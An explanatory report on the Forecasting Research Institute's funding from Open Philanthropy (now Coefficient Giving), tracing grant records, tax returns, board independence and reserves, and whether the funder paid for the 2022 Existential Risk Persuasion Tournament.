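# The Forecasting Research Institute: its funding from Open Philanthropy, its governance and its independence

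## The institute, its main funder and who paid for the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a US nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions on high-stakes questions and how decision-makers can use those predictions. It asks subject experts and skilled generalists to give probabilities for outcomes in areas such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded it in 2022 and is its chief scientist.

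Most of FRI's publicly recorded funding comes from grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and has funded work to prevent one for a decade. FRI collects estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is, so it matters whether FRI can publish estimates that its funder finds unwelcome.

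Open Philanthropy funds FRI but says it did not pay for the institute's best-known study, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The available evidence mostly supports this, though one question from 2021 remains unresolved.

### What FRI does

FRI grew out of Tetlock's earlier research. From 1984 to 2003, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts often did little better than chance and usually did worse than simple extrapolation. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, later ran forecasting tournaments, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, easily beat the other entrants. The team called its most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters", a term now used for anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

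Those tournaments used questions that resolve fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to go beyond this when it announced itself in December 2022 on the online forum of the effective altruism movement. It would do basic research on how to handle very low probabilities, outcomes decades away and topics too complex for a single number. It would also do practical work, including choosing questions that bear on real decisions and using forecasts to find out where two camps disagree. Its first planned projects included a quick test for spotting accurate forecasters and a set of early indicators of danger from AI. The core team consisted of Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs.

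The programme has changed little since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists expert panels on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk; new ways to elicit honest long-run forecasts; and "conditional" forecasts, which estimate how a risk would change if a government adopted a given policy.

### Open Philanthropy and the money behind it

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

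The word "recommended" in the grant records is literal. Open Philanthropy's staff find a project, investigate it and propose a sum, and another body, often Good Ventures, pays. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million of these recommendations and made about $4 million in grants in additional areas of its own interest. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so in practice Open Philanthropy does the investigation behind a recommended grant. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* says that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

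That has begun to change, which is the official reason for the new name. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the name on 18 November 2025, it said it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice as much so far in 2025. Good Ventures is still by far the largest source, with over $4 billion given through the partnership, but a grant that Coefficient Giving recommends today may come from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

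Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. It argues that companies advancing AI collect the rewards quickly and for themselves, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. In its view, competition therefore leads these companies to spend too little on safety, and philanthropy can fill part of the gap. It also says there is only a "narrow window" to put safeguards in place.

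Forecasting is a separate line of giving for Open Philanthropy, but its list of focus areas put forecasting under "Global Catastrophic Risks", next to AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers also have a use for forecasting research, since they often write down predictions about the grants they approve.

### Three grants to Tetlock before FRI existed

Open Philanthropy's staff approached Tetlock about funding after seeing his December 2015 Twitter post about the Alpha Pundit Challenge, a proposal to turn well-known commentators' vague predictions into numbers that people could later check. In March 2016 they recommended a grant of $500,000. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* explains the decision at length. Tetlock could spend the money on any of his forecasting work. The most likely uses were pilots of the pundit project and of a second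 project, in which experts on both sides of a polarised issue would write and answer forecasting questions about it.

Open Philanthropy made the grant because it wanted forecasts to become a normal part of policy debate; its reasoning had little to do with AI or catastrophe. It described the grant as a one-off outside its focus areas and called it "fairly speculative". Its staff worried that Tetlock would have little time for the projects and that their money might displace someone else's; another funder had already given $200,000. They gave a 50% chance that the pundit project or something like it would convert five more predictions by the end of 2016.

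A larger grant followed in mid-2017. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017) lists the total as $1,550,000, including a $250,000 top-up in February 2019. The money was for building and pre-testing a system that rewards people for good reasoning in a shared discussion, such as a policy debate. Tetlock was to lead the work with Barbara Mellers, also at Pennsylvania, and Daniel Kahneman of Princeton. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

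Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes the third grant, made in October 2021, in a single sentence. The grant provided $275,000 for a team under Tetlock to develop a detailed plan for "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament". The aim was to learn how to elicit accurate forecasts about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events.

The three grants total $2,325,000. All of the money went to the University of Pennsylvania, and the last award came about eight months before the XPT opened.

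### The tournament and how it worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and was about existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a forum post on the findings, reverses those two numbers.) Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, over four stages, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. The questions covered AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, with horizons from under three years to more than thirty.

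Long horizons make scoring difficult, because nobody can compute an accuracy score in 2022 for a forecast about 2100. An ordinary tournament can use something like the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and over many questions forecasters get their lowest score by reporting what they really believe.

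Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued for "reciprocal scoring" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers split strong forecasters at random into two groups and ask each group to predict the other's median answer, which allows feedback within days. If the groups cannot coordinate, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's median should be the answer that careful study of the question suggests, so forecasters have a reason to make an honest effort. Karger and colleagues admit that this holds only if the rules make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive, and they treat the result as an imperfect proxy for accuracy. The method rewards forecasters for predicting informed opinion, which can be wrong.

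FRI launched publicly slightly later. The call for participants described the organisers as Tetlock's research team, and FRI's launch announcement called the XPT its group's "recently completed project". The people were largely the same. Karger and colleagues thanked Rosenberg for "extensive support", and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal article on the tournament, lists Karger and Rosenberg first.

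### Who paid for it

The clearest evidence comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that backs projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the fund's report on its grants up to that month, lists $200,000 to Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock for "existential risk forecasting tournaments". The entry originally listed $572,000, but according to an update, another donor covered $372,000 of that. The fund's share, about 35%, was still the largest of its 18 grants in that round.

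Bergal and colleagues also summarise the original plan, which looks much like the XPT. Experts would choose ten long-run questions about existential risk and twenty short-run ones as early warnings. Two groups of superforecasters would answer the same questions, with a standard scoring rule for the short-run questions and reciprocal scoring for the long-run ones. Mixed teams would then write the most persuasive case they could for the superforecasters' medians, and would earn more the further they moved the experts on the other team. The plan also included a test, on a representative sample of the public, of whether forecasts are more useful with explanations than as numbers alone.

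Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and wrote up this grant, said the main reason for it was credibility. She thought the best available odds on existential catastrophe came from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and that a tournament under Tetlock's name could produce figures that outsiders would trust more. She was concerned that the three organisers knew more about forecasting than about existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel, a contact in that field, to check in with them regularly.

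Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy at the time, as she discloses in the report. She adds that the views are hers and not her employer's, and warns readers not to treat a grant from the fund as a sign of what Open Philanthropy will do. She was right to disclose this, but an Open Philanthropy employee still made the written case for the tournament while spending another organisation's money. It is unclear whether any of that money came from Open Philanthropy. Bergal and colleagues mention $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and nothing from Open Philanthropy, but they do not list all the fund's donors.

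They also do not name the donor of the $372,000, who paid almost two thirds of the stated cost. One known backer of the team is Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It assessed Tetlock's plans in November 2020, and its members paid for the 2022 paper on reciprocal scoring. Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* reports that Tetlock had since won grants from other funders. It does not name those funders or say that Founders Pledge members paid for the tournament.

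Open Philanthropy has twice denied funding the 2022 tournament. Muehlhauser, who investigated the 2017 grant, endorsed the project in the call for participants and noted there that it "wasn't funded by Open Philanthropy". In September 2023, Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*: "We did not provide any funding specifically for the XPT". He was announcing a prize that Open Philanthropy awarded after the tournament for FRI's write-up of it. Muehlhauser's statement carries more weight because he made it before the tournament began, when nobody knew the results.

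The word "specifically" does not rule out the $275,000 planning grant, which may have been for a different and probably bigger tournament. The dates favour this reading. By July 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund had approved a proposal with a budget, a number of questions and a scoring method, so the team hardly needed money in October to plan a merely "possible" tournament. The 2022 paper, in effect a long plan for tournaments of this kind, credits members of Founders Pledge and not Open Philanthropy. The team also had further rounds in mind. After the XPT, Avital Morris and FRI described it as the first version of an iterative process and sketched an "XPT-2".

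On the other reading, the planning money helped pay for the XPT's preparation. Tetlock led both efforts, both concerned distant events that are hard to score, and Bergal's phrase "the original plan" suggests that somebody revised the design before June 2022. Open Philanthropy could have paid for some of that revision without funding the tournament itself. The first reading seems more likely, but these documents don't settle the matter. If the second is right, Open Philanthropy contributed up to $275,000 to preparation, nearly half the tournament's stated cost, and Schukraft's denial is accurate but narrower than most readers would take it to be.

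In his endorsement, Muehlhauser also wrote that he expected "to fund later x-risk-related forecasting work", which would ideally draw on lessons from the tournament. According to Open Philanthropy, it did not fund the XPT, but the organisers had good reason to think that it might fund later work. In December 2022, the month of FRI's public launch, Open Philanthropy recommended its first grants to the institute.

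## The grants on public record

Open Philanthropy recommended nine awards to FRI between December 2022 and February 2025, worth $18,325,525 in total. The first and the latest make up 89% of the money. Including the three earlier grants to Tetlock's team at the University of Pennsylvania, Open Philanthropy's support totals about $20.65 million.

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose | Focus area |
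|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $6,305,675 (two grants) | Three years | Advance the science of forecasting to improve policy and reduce existential risk | Global catastrophic risks |
| Between December 2022 and September 2023 (inferred) | $150,000 | Not stated | Bring together forecasters who disagree about existential risk from AI | AI risk |
| September 2023 | $75,000 (prize) | None | Recognise the write-up of the XPT | Global catastrophic risks |
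| After September 2023 (inferred) | $60,000 | Not stated | Analyse forecasting accuracy in large competitions | Forecasting |
| By September 2024 (inferred) | $100,000 | Not stated | Work on a benchmark of language models' forecasting | AI risk |
| April 2024 | $125,000 | Three months | Define and forecast "red-line" evaluations of advanced AI | AI risk |
| October 2024 | $358,850 | Not stated | Define and forecast "tripwire" evaluations of advanced AI | AI risk |
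| October 2024 | $1,071,000 | Two years | Create a panel of AI experts who make regular forecasts | AI risk |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 (two grants) | Three years | Advance the science of forecasting and make it more relevant to high-stakes policy | Forecasting |

"AI risk" here is short for Open Philanthropy's focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Three of the dates are inferences. Open Philanthropy's website listed related grants, apparently newest first, which puts the project on AI disagreement before the September 2023 prize and the analysis of past competitions after it. The benchmark grant presumably came before September 2024, when the first paper on the benchmark appeared.

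Good Ventures lists at least six of the nine awards among its own grants, including both large ones, so it appears to have paid about $18.0 million of the $18.3 million.

The total may understate how much Coefficient Giving has paid FRI. FRI's chief executive wrote in 2026, in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, that the institute had completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. If Coefficient Giving paid for that work under contract, the payment might not appear in a list of grants.

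### The two large awards

The December 2022 award was for research on forecasting techniques and a new "modular forecasting platform". Open Philanthropy described it as following the 2021 planning grant to Tetlock, so by the funder's own account, the award to FRI continued work it had already funded at Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in June 2023 but did not say by how much or why. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* gives the same sum and the December date.

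The February 2025 award is larger than the first, both in total and per year. Averaged over their terms, the first award is worth about $2.1 million a year and the second about $3.4 million, or about 60% more. If both terms began when Open Philanthropy made the awards, they overlapped for most of 2025.

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists three kinds of work for the second award: researching how to forecast existential risks, estimating those risks, and identifying their early warning signs. The title suggests that FRI has some freedom to choose its studies, and the description doesn't name any particular study. But the funder set the general direction, which is existential risk.

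People outside the two organisations cannot match these awards to publications very precisely. FRI's output in 2025 included a study of AI and bioweapons in July, a check on the accuracy of the XPT's short-run forecasts in September, an update on how well language models forecast in October and the launch of LEAP in November. Some of these projects also had their own grants. Some of FRI's work is also confidential, including research on AI and cybersecurity that it had completed but not yet published when its chief executive wrote in 2026.

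In one publication, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) do state that a grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the research. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about growth, jobs and inequality in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave one set of forecasts based on everything they expected to happen, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. Readers can therefore separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects. The descriptions of the smaller grants don't mention a study like this, so one of the two large grants probably paid for it.

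### Smaller grants for particular projects

In the $150,000 project, superforecasters and AI specialists discussed their disagreements about existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which arguments drove the disagreement. FRI divided participants into a "concerned" and a "sceptical" group and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger risk. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

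The $75,000 prize paid for no new work. It is unclear which publication, if any, came out of the $60,000 for analysing past competitions.

**ForecastBench.** The $100,000 grant supported a collaboration with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The collaboration produced ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented as a test that language models cannot pass by memorising answers. Every question is about the future, so no answer exists when a model submits its forecast.

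An automated system collects questions each night from prediction markets, forecasting websites and public datasets such as records of armed conflict and economic statistics. Every two weeks it releases a set of 1,000. Teams get 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts, too little time for people to answer by hand. In some rounds, superforecasters and members of the public answer 200 of the same questions. The benchmark uses the Brier score, and until a market question resolves, it compares each forecast with the market's current estimate. Reciprocal scoring in the XPT similarly uses informed opinion in place of an outcome that nobody knows yet.

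In the first round, in 2024, Karger and colleagues tested 17 models. Superforecasters clearly beat the best of them, and the leading models did about as well as the general public's median forecast. The gap between superforecasters and the best models has since narrowed. In 2026 FRI's chief executive wrote that, on current trends, AI forecasts could match those of the best humans in roughly a year.

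Coefficient Giving later treated ForecastBench as a standard for other applicants. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, it told anyone planning a new accuracy test to make a strong case that the test would improve on existing ones, and it named ForecastBench first among those.

The grant came through an earlier request for proposals to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. FRI's chief executive says that the XPT partly inspired the funder to issue a request for better AI benchmarks. If that was the same request, FRI's research helped shape a funding call that later gave FRI money. This would not be improper, and $100,000 is a small part of the total, but it would mean that the two organisations influence each other.

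Two grants totalling $483,850 were for "operationalizing" red-line and tripwire evaluations, which test whether an AI system has become capable enough to call for new safeguards. "Operationalizing" is the funder's word for specifying the task and the score that would show this capability. Forecasters can then estimate when a model will reach that score and how much danger would follow.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations*, the first of these grants funded a three-month project and was part of a funding stream on the real-world effects of systems built from language models. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes the second grant, made six months later and nearly three times as large, as a follow-up to the first.

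The July 2025 bioweapons study fits both descriptions, although there is no record that these grants paid for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain scores and if governments or companies adopted certain safeguards.

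The October 2024 grant of $1,071,000 paid for a panel of AI experts called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who come from industry, academia and other fields and give forecasts every month. The aim is to replace bold general claims about AI with predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

Open Philanthropy published two descriptions of this grant, so it is easy to count twice. In what appears to be the earlier one, Open Philanthropy called the grantee the "Forecasting Research Initiative" and said that the panel would forecast "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". Good Ventures' record used the same wrong name. In its later description, Open Philanthropy corrected the name and said that the panel would forecast "AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts, and other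 topics". Both descriptions give the same sum and term.

The new wording matches what LEAP became. Either the project broadened after the award and the funder accepted the change, or the first description loosely summarized a plan that was always broad. If the project did broaden, that would be modest evidence of FRI's independence, since a funder worried about dangerous AI would have paid for a panel that also studies ordinary economic effects. But there is no public explanation of the change, and the funder could equally have suggested it.

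### How much of the money is for AI

Open Philanthropy filed five of the nine awards under AI risk. Those five total $1,804,850, or 9.8% of the money awarded. Forecasting grants make up another 55%, and grants for global catastrophic risks make up 35%.

FRI's chief executive described the institute's spending very differently in 2026, writing that "the bulk of our funding has gone toward AI-focused forecasting projects" or toward automating forecasting research. The chief executive's examples were LEAP, the work on AI and bioweapons, the study of AI's economic effects and ForecastBench.

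Both accounts can be true, because a grant's focus area shows which part of Open Philanthropy's programme it belonged to, not what the grantee went on to study. The economic study, for example, is entirely about AI, yet none of the grants filed under AI risk appears to have paid for it. ForecastBench probably also draws on general money, since it needs continuous upkeep and repeated surveys of superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues describe as expensive.

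The grants' focus areas are inconsistent. The description of the $150,000 grant puts it under AI risk, but a list of related grants on the same website tagged it "Forecasting". The December 2022 award could hardly have gone under forecasting, which became an official focus area only around the start of 2024, as Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*.

The labels may understate the AI share. If "the bulk" means just over half, and FRI spends all $18.3 million in that proportion, then roughly $7.4 million or more filed under other headings goes to AI or to automated forecasting. The true figure could be much higher, and it is likely to rise, since the chief executive expects tools for AI-produced forecasts to become "a much larger part" of FRI's work.

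But the chief executive's category is also wider than the funder's. A survey about wages and growth counts as AI-focused but is not about catastrophe, and ForecastBench measures how well models predict events of all kinds. The 9.8% therefore understates FRI's work on AI, although "the bulk" would overstate the share of its work that concerns AI disasters. That share matters more for judging whether FRI's funding and its funder's beliefs could bias its results, but the public figures are not enough to estimate it.

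### Other funders

FRI's home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting for the public good*, credits "Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic foundations" but does not name the other foundations. The economic study credits only Open Philanthropy. Members of Founders Pledge backed the team before FRI's public launch, but that is not evidence that they support the institute now.

Collaborators' employers presumably contribute some staff time. Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which published the economic study as a working paper, and many of FRI's co-authors hold university posts.

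A potentially more important gap is whether AI companies have paid FRI. FRI's chief executive says the institute has informed companies' decisions on what safeguards to adopt as their models grow more capable, and mentions "some focused partnerships" in this area without saying who, if anyone, paid for them. Payment from a company would reduce FRI's dependence on Coefficient Giving but create a different conflict of interest, because FRI forecasts the risks of such companies' products.

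### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting programme in 2026, little more than two years after making forecasting an official focus area. It announced the closure on 25 February in an update to its request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It had offered around $8–10 million through the request, and the application deadline had passed less than three weeks earlier. It told applicants that it would still evaluate their proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned.

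The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it will "continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI", but does not say which grantees it considers key.

FRI was probably the fund's largest recipient in 2025, the fund's last full year. An unofficial tally, which Coefficient Giving has not confirmed, puts the fund's grants that year at $15.9 million. If the tally is right, FRI's $10.08 million was about 63% of the total. That percentage overstates FRI's share of the fund's yearly budget, because the award covers three years of work.

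The closure need not affect money already awarded. If the large award's term began in February 2025, it lasts until early 2028. LEAP's funding is less secure. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025) describes a three-year project, but the panel grant covers two years. That grant ends in October 2026 if its term began with the award, or in late 2027 if it began at the launch, which is still a year before the project ends. FRI will have to cover the difference from its general funds or find new money.

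FRI may have to seek its next large grant from a fund whose main concern is AI. Its recent work makes it a stronger candidate there than most forecasting groups. But studies of nuclear risk, or of forecasting methods with no particular link to AI, would be harder to justify to such a fund, so FRI would have a financial reason to propose fewer of them. That would affect which questions FRI asks, even if the funder never tried to influence the answers.

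## What the tax returns show about structure and dependence

Open Philanthropy had no formal power over FRI's board, but grants it recommended appear to account for about 85% of the contributions FRI recorded from 2022 to 2024. At the end of 2024, FRI's net assets would have covered a little over two years of spending at that year's rate.

These figures come from Form 990, the annual public return in which US tax-exempt organisations report their finances, board and policies. FRI's latest available return covers 2024, and Siviq, a site that republishes tax data, reproduces most of it. The 2025 return may have only just reached the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, the IRS received the 2022 and 2023 returns in mid-November of the following year.

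### Board, policies and pay

FRI is a Delaware nonprofit, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charitable, scientific and educational organisations. It has no members or shareholders, so its board of directors is its highest authority.

The board had five voting directors in 2024. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive and treasurer, worked full time and was the only director FRI paid. Philip Tetlock, the president, worked 30 hours a week. Lyle Ungar, Jennifer Lerner and Eva Vivalt each worked about an hour a week. These three could outvote Rosenberg and Tetlock, who run the institute.

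On the form, the IRS asks whether anyone other than the board can appoint a director, and whether any governance decision, such as closing the organisation, needs outside approval. FRI answered no to both, so its funders had no right to a board seat and no veto over such decisions. The questions don't cover ordinary grant agreements, which could still attach conditions to particular studies.

FRI reported four of its five directors as independent. Filers must use the form's own definition of the word, as IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* explains, and it differs from other meanings. A director has to meet four conditions throughout the year:

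- Neither the organisation nor a related one paid the director as an officer or employee.
- The director did not earn more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the director nor a family member had dealings with the organisation that it must report as transactions with insiders.
- Neither the director nor a family member had dealings of that kind with a related organisation.

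Rosenberg does not meet the first condition, so the four independent directors must include Tetlock, FRI's co-founder and president, who spends most of the working week on it. A director who donates to FRI could also count as independent, even if they supplied all of its money.

The definition of independence also leaves out professional ties. Ungar and Tetlock have both worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and a paper by Grossmann, Ross and colleagues lists both as co-authors with that affiliation. Rosenberg has published with Tetlock, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip Tetlock*. The definition also ignores whether the same funder has paid for a director's other research, as Open Philanthropy did for Tetlock's. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they make the count of four independent directors out of five weak evidence that the board is distant from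 the founder or the funder.

Under FRI's conflict-of-interest policy, directors sign a statement every year and must declare any new conflict immediately. But the IRS defines a conflict as a chance to benefit financially from one's own decision, directly or through family or a business. A director who wanted to avoid upsetting a funder for the institute's sake would have nothing to declare under that definition.

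FRI had an independent audit in 2024 and reports that a committee oversees the audit. An outside accountant prepared the tax return, and one person, Rosenberg, reviewed it as both CEO and treasurer. FRI also gave the board a copy before filing. The institute supplies its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. Charity Navigator's *Forecasting Research Institute* marks FRI down for not putting the return on its website.

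Rosenberg received $158,362 in 2024, plus $5,927 in benefits. FRI reports that its board or a committee approved the pay after looking at a salary survey and other organisations' returns. But on the same return, FRI answered no when asked whether it had followed the IRS's full process for setting a chief executive's pay. That process also requires the board to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and to document its reasoning at the time. FRI may have missed one of those steps or filled in the form inconsistently.

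### Income, spending and reserves

The table combines the 2024 return with figures for 2022 from Grantable and for 2023 from Intellispect, two other sites that republish tax data.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $5,352,800 | $225,000 | $3,014,850 |
| Total income | $5,352,800 | $235,026 | $3,099,314 |
| Spending | $320 | $1,435,017 | $2,293,916 |
| Surplus or deficit | $5,352,480 | −$1,199,991 | $805,398 |
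| Total assets at year-end | $5,352,480 | $4,207,371 | $5,071,589 |

FRI's 2023 deficit results mostly from its use of accrual accounting, under which an organisation records a firm multi-year grant as income when it receives the commitment, even if the money arrives later. FRI therefore recorded $5.35 million in 2022, when it had barely begun to operate, and spent much of it over the next two years. If it had spread that income evenly over the award's three years, it would have reported a surplus of roughly $580,000 for 2023.

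Spending rose by 60% in 2024. Salaries and benefits came to $886,493. FRI paid forecasters $501,943, or 22% of all spending, and consultants $318,546. Recruiting study participants cost another $53,034. Quorum Research received $194,844 for a platform for running forecasting studies. Fundraising cost only $29,450, which is plausible for an institute with few large donors.

The audited accounts also include $511,472 in donated services and facilities, which Form 990 leaves out of both income and spending. FRI does not say who donated them. The figure may include Tetlock's unpaid hours and the time of collaborators paid by universities or other employers. If so, FRI's research costs more than its reported spending, and its grants don't cover all of it.

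FRI reported no fee income in any of the three years. Its chief executive has mentioned commissioned research for Coefficient Giving and partnerships related to AI companies' safeguards. If either brought in fees, FRI received them after 2024 or recorded them as contributions.

At the end of 2024 FRI had net assets of $5,030,768, mostly in securities and money-market funds. Donors had restricted $2,655,151 of this to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $2,375,617 would have paid for about a year of work at the 2024 rate. A year earlier FRI had reported net assets of $4,154,743, none of it restricted, so its total reserves grew during 2024 while the amount it could spend freely fell.

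### Matching the accounts to the grants

Public copies of the return omit donors' names, but the amounts match the grant records closely enough to infer where most of the money came from.

In 2022, FRI's contributions were $5,352,800, exactly twice the amount of a Good Ventures grant that Cause IQ lists as $2,676,400 for "Advancing the Science of Forecasting". Granted's *Forecasting Research Institute*, which draws on foundations' tax returns, dates that payment to 2023. FRI probably recorded the whole commitment in 2022 and received at least half the money the next year. It had no grants outstanding at the end of 2023, so the rest had arrived by then.

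Open Philanthropy lists its December 2022 award as $6,305,675, which is $952,875 more than FRI recorded that year. Organisations may record future payments at slightly less than face value, but this probably does not explain the gap, because a 15% reduction would be large for a three-year award and the exact doubling suggests that FRI made no reduction. The funder's revision of June 2023 does not explain it either, since FRI's 2023 contributions leave no room for an increase. The difference remains unexplained, though another organisation may have received part of the award on FRI's behalf.

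FRI recorded $225,000 in contributions in 2023, which equals the $150,000 grant for the project on AI disagreement plus the $75,000 XPT prize. If those two awards are the source, all of that year's recorded contributions came from awards linked to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's five remaining awards before 2025 total $1,714,850. They funded the AI expert panel, tripwire evaluations, red-line evaluations, the forecasting benchmark and the analysis of past competitions. Subtracting them from FRI's 2024 contributions leaves exactly $1,300,000. The round remainder suggests that all five awards belong in 2024 and that FRI also had other support that year.

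FRI was still owed $535,500 in grants at the end of 2024, exactly half of Open Philanthropy's $1,071,000 grant for the panel, so it had apparently recorded the full grant but had received only the first half.

Most of the other $1.3 million probably came with restrictions. FRI had no restricted funds at the start of 2024, and by the end of the year its restricted funds exceeded the total of all five Open Philanthropy awards by $940,301. At least that much must have come from other donors, provided that the matches are right and FRI did not reclassify older funds.

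### The public support test

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations, which face stricter rules. FRI claims to be a public charity because it draws enough of its support from the public. IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) set out the calculation, which normally covers the current year and the four before it. FRI had only three years to count in 2024:

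1. Add contributions and investment income to get total support. For FRI this is $8,592,650 + $87,304 = $8,679,954.
2. Take 2% of total support, $173,599. This is the most that counts as public support from any one donor, with certain relatives and businesses treated as part of the same donor.
3. Add up whatever donors gave above that cap. FRI reported an excess of $5,948,051.
4. Subtract the excess from contributions. This leaves public support of $2,644,599.
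5. Divide public support by total support. The result is 30.5%.

An organisation passes if the ratio is at least one third. FRI was about $249,000 short. An organisation with a ratio between 10% and one third can still qualify if the "facts and circumstances" show that it is publicly supported, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. The IRS considers whether the organisation continually seeks money from the public or from other charities, whether its board represents broad public interests, and whether it serves the public directly.

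The cap does not apply to governments or publicly supported charities, on the reasoning that their money already comes from a broad public. It does apply to private foundations, as The Tax Adviser notes, and to companies. But a wealthy donor can give to a community foundation, which is often a public charity, and the foundation can then pay the grant. That grant may count in full as public support even if one person supplied the money.

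#### How much came from one donor

If only FRI's largest donor exceeded the cap, that donor gave the excess plus the $173,599 that counted as public support. The total is $6,121,650, or 71% of FRI's contributions over the three years.

The grant records support this estimate. The $5,352,800 from 2022, the two awards from 2023, and the 2024 awards for past competitions, red-line evaluations and tripwire evaluations add up to $6,121,650, exactly the same figure. Good Ventures is almost certainly the donor. If two unrelated donors had exceeded the cap instead, their combined gifts would be about $6.3 million, and the exact match would be a coincidence.

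The total excludes the $1,071,000 panel grant. Good Ventures lists that grant on its website, but if it had paid the money itself, FRI's excess would have been $1,071,000 higher, so a public charity probably paid it. A listing by Good Ventures is therefore weak evidence of who paid a grant, and the foundation may have provided less of FRI's funding than it lists on its website.

The organisation that chose a grant matters more for judging dependence than the one that paid it. Awards linked to Open Philanthropy, including the panel and the $100,000 benchmark grant, come to $7,292,650, or 85% of contributions. The public support ratio does not fully reflect this dependence. If Good Ventures had paid for the panel directly, the ratio would have been 18% instead of 30.5%, even though FRI would have depended on Open Philanthropy just as much.

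In these calculations, one donor seems to account for the whole excess, so no other private foundation or company can have given more than $173,599 directly over the three years. The unidentified $1.3 million must have come mainly through public charities or governments, or from at least eight donors who each gave no more than that amount. FRI could still have received a company's money through a charity, but a large direct donation from an AI company before 2025 looks very unlikely.

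#### When the test begins to matter

FRI does not have to pass the public support test until its 2027 tax year. A new organisation counts as publicly supported for its first five tax years, which for FRI are 2022 to 2026. FRI ticked the box for this exemption in 2024.

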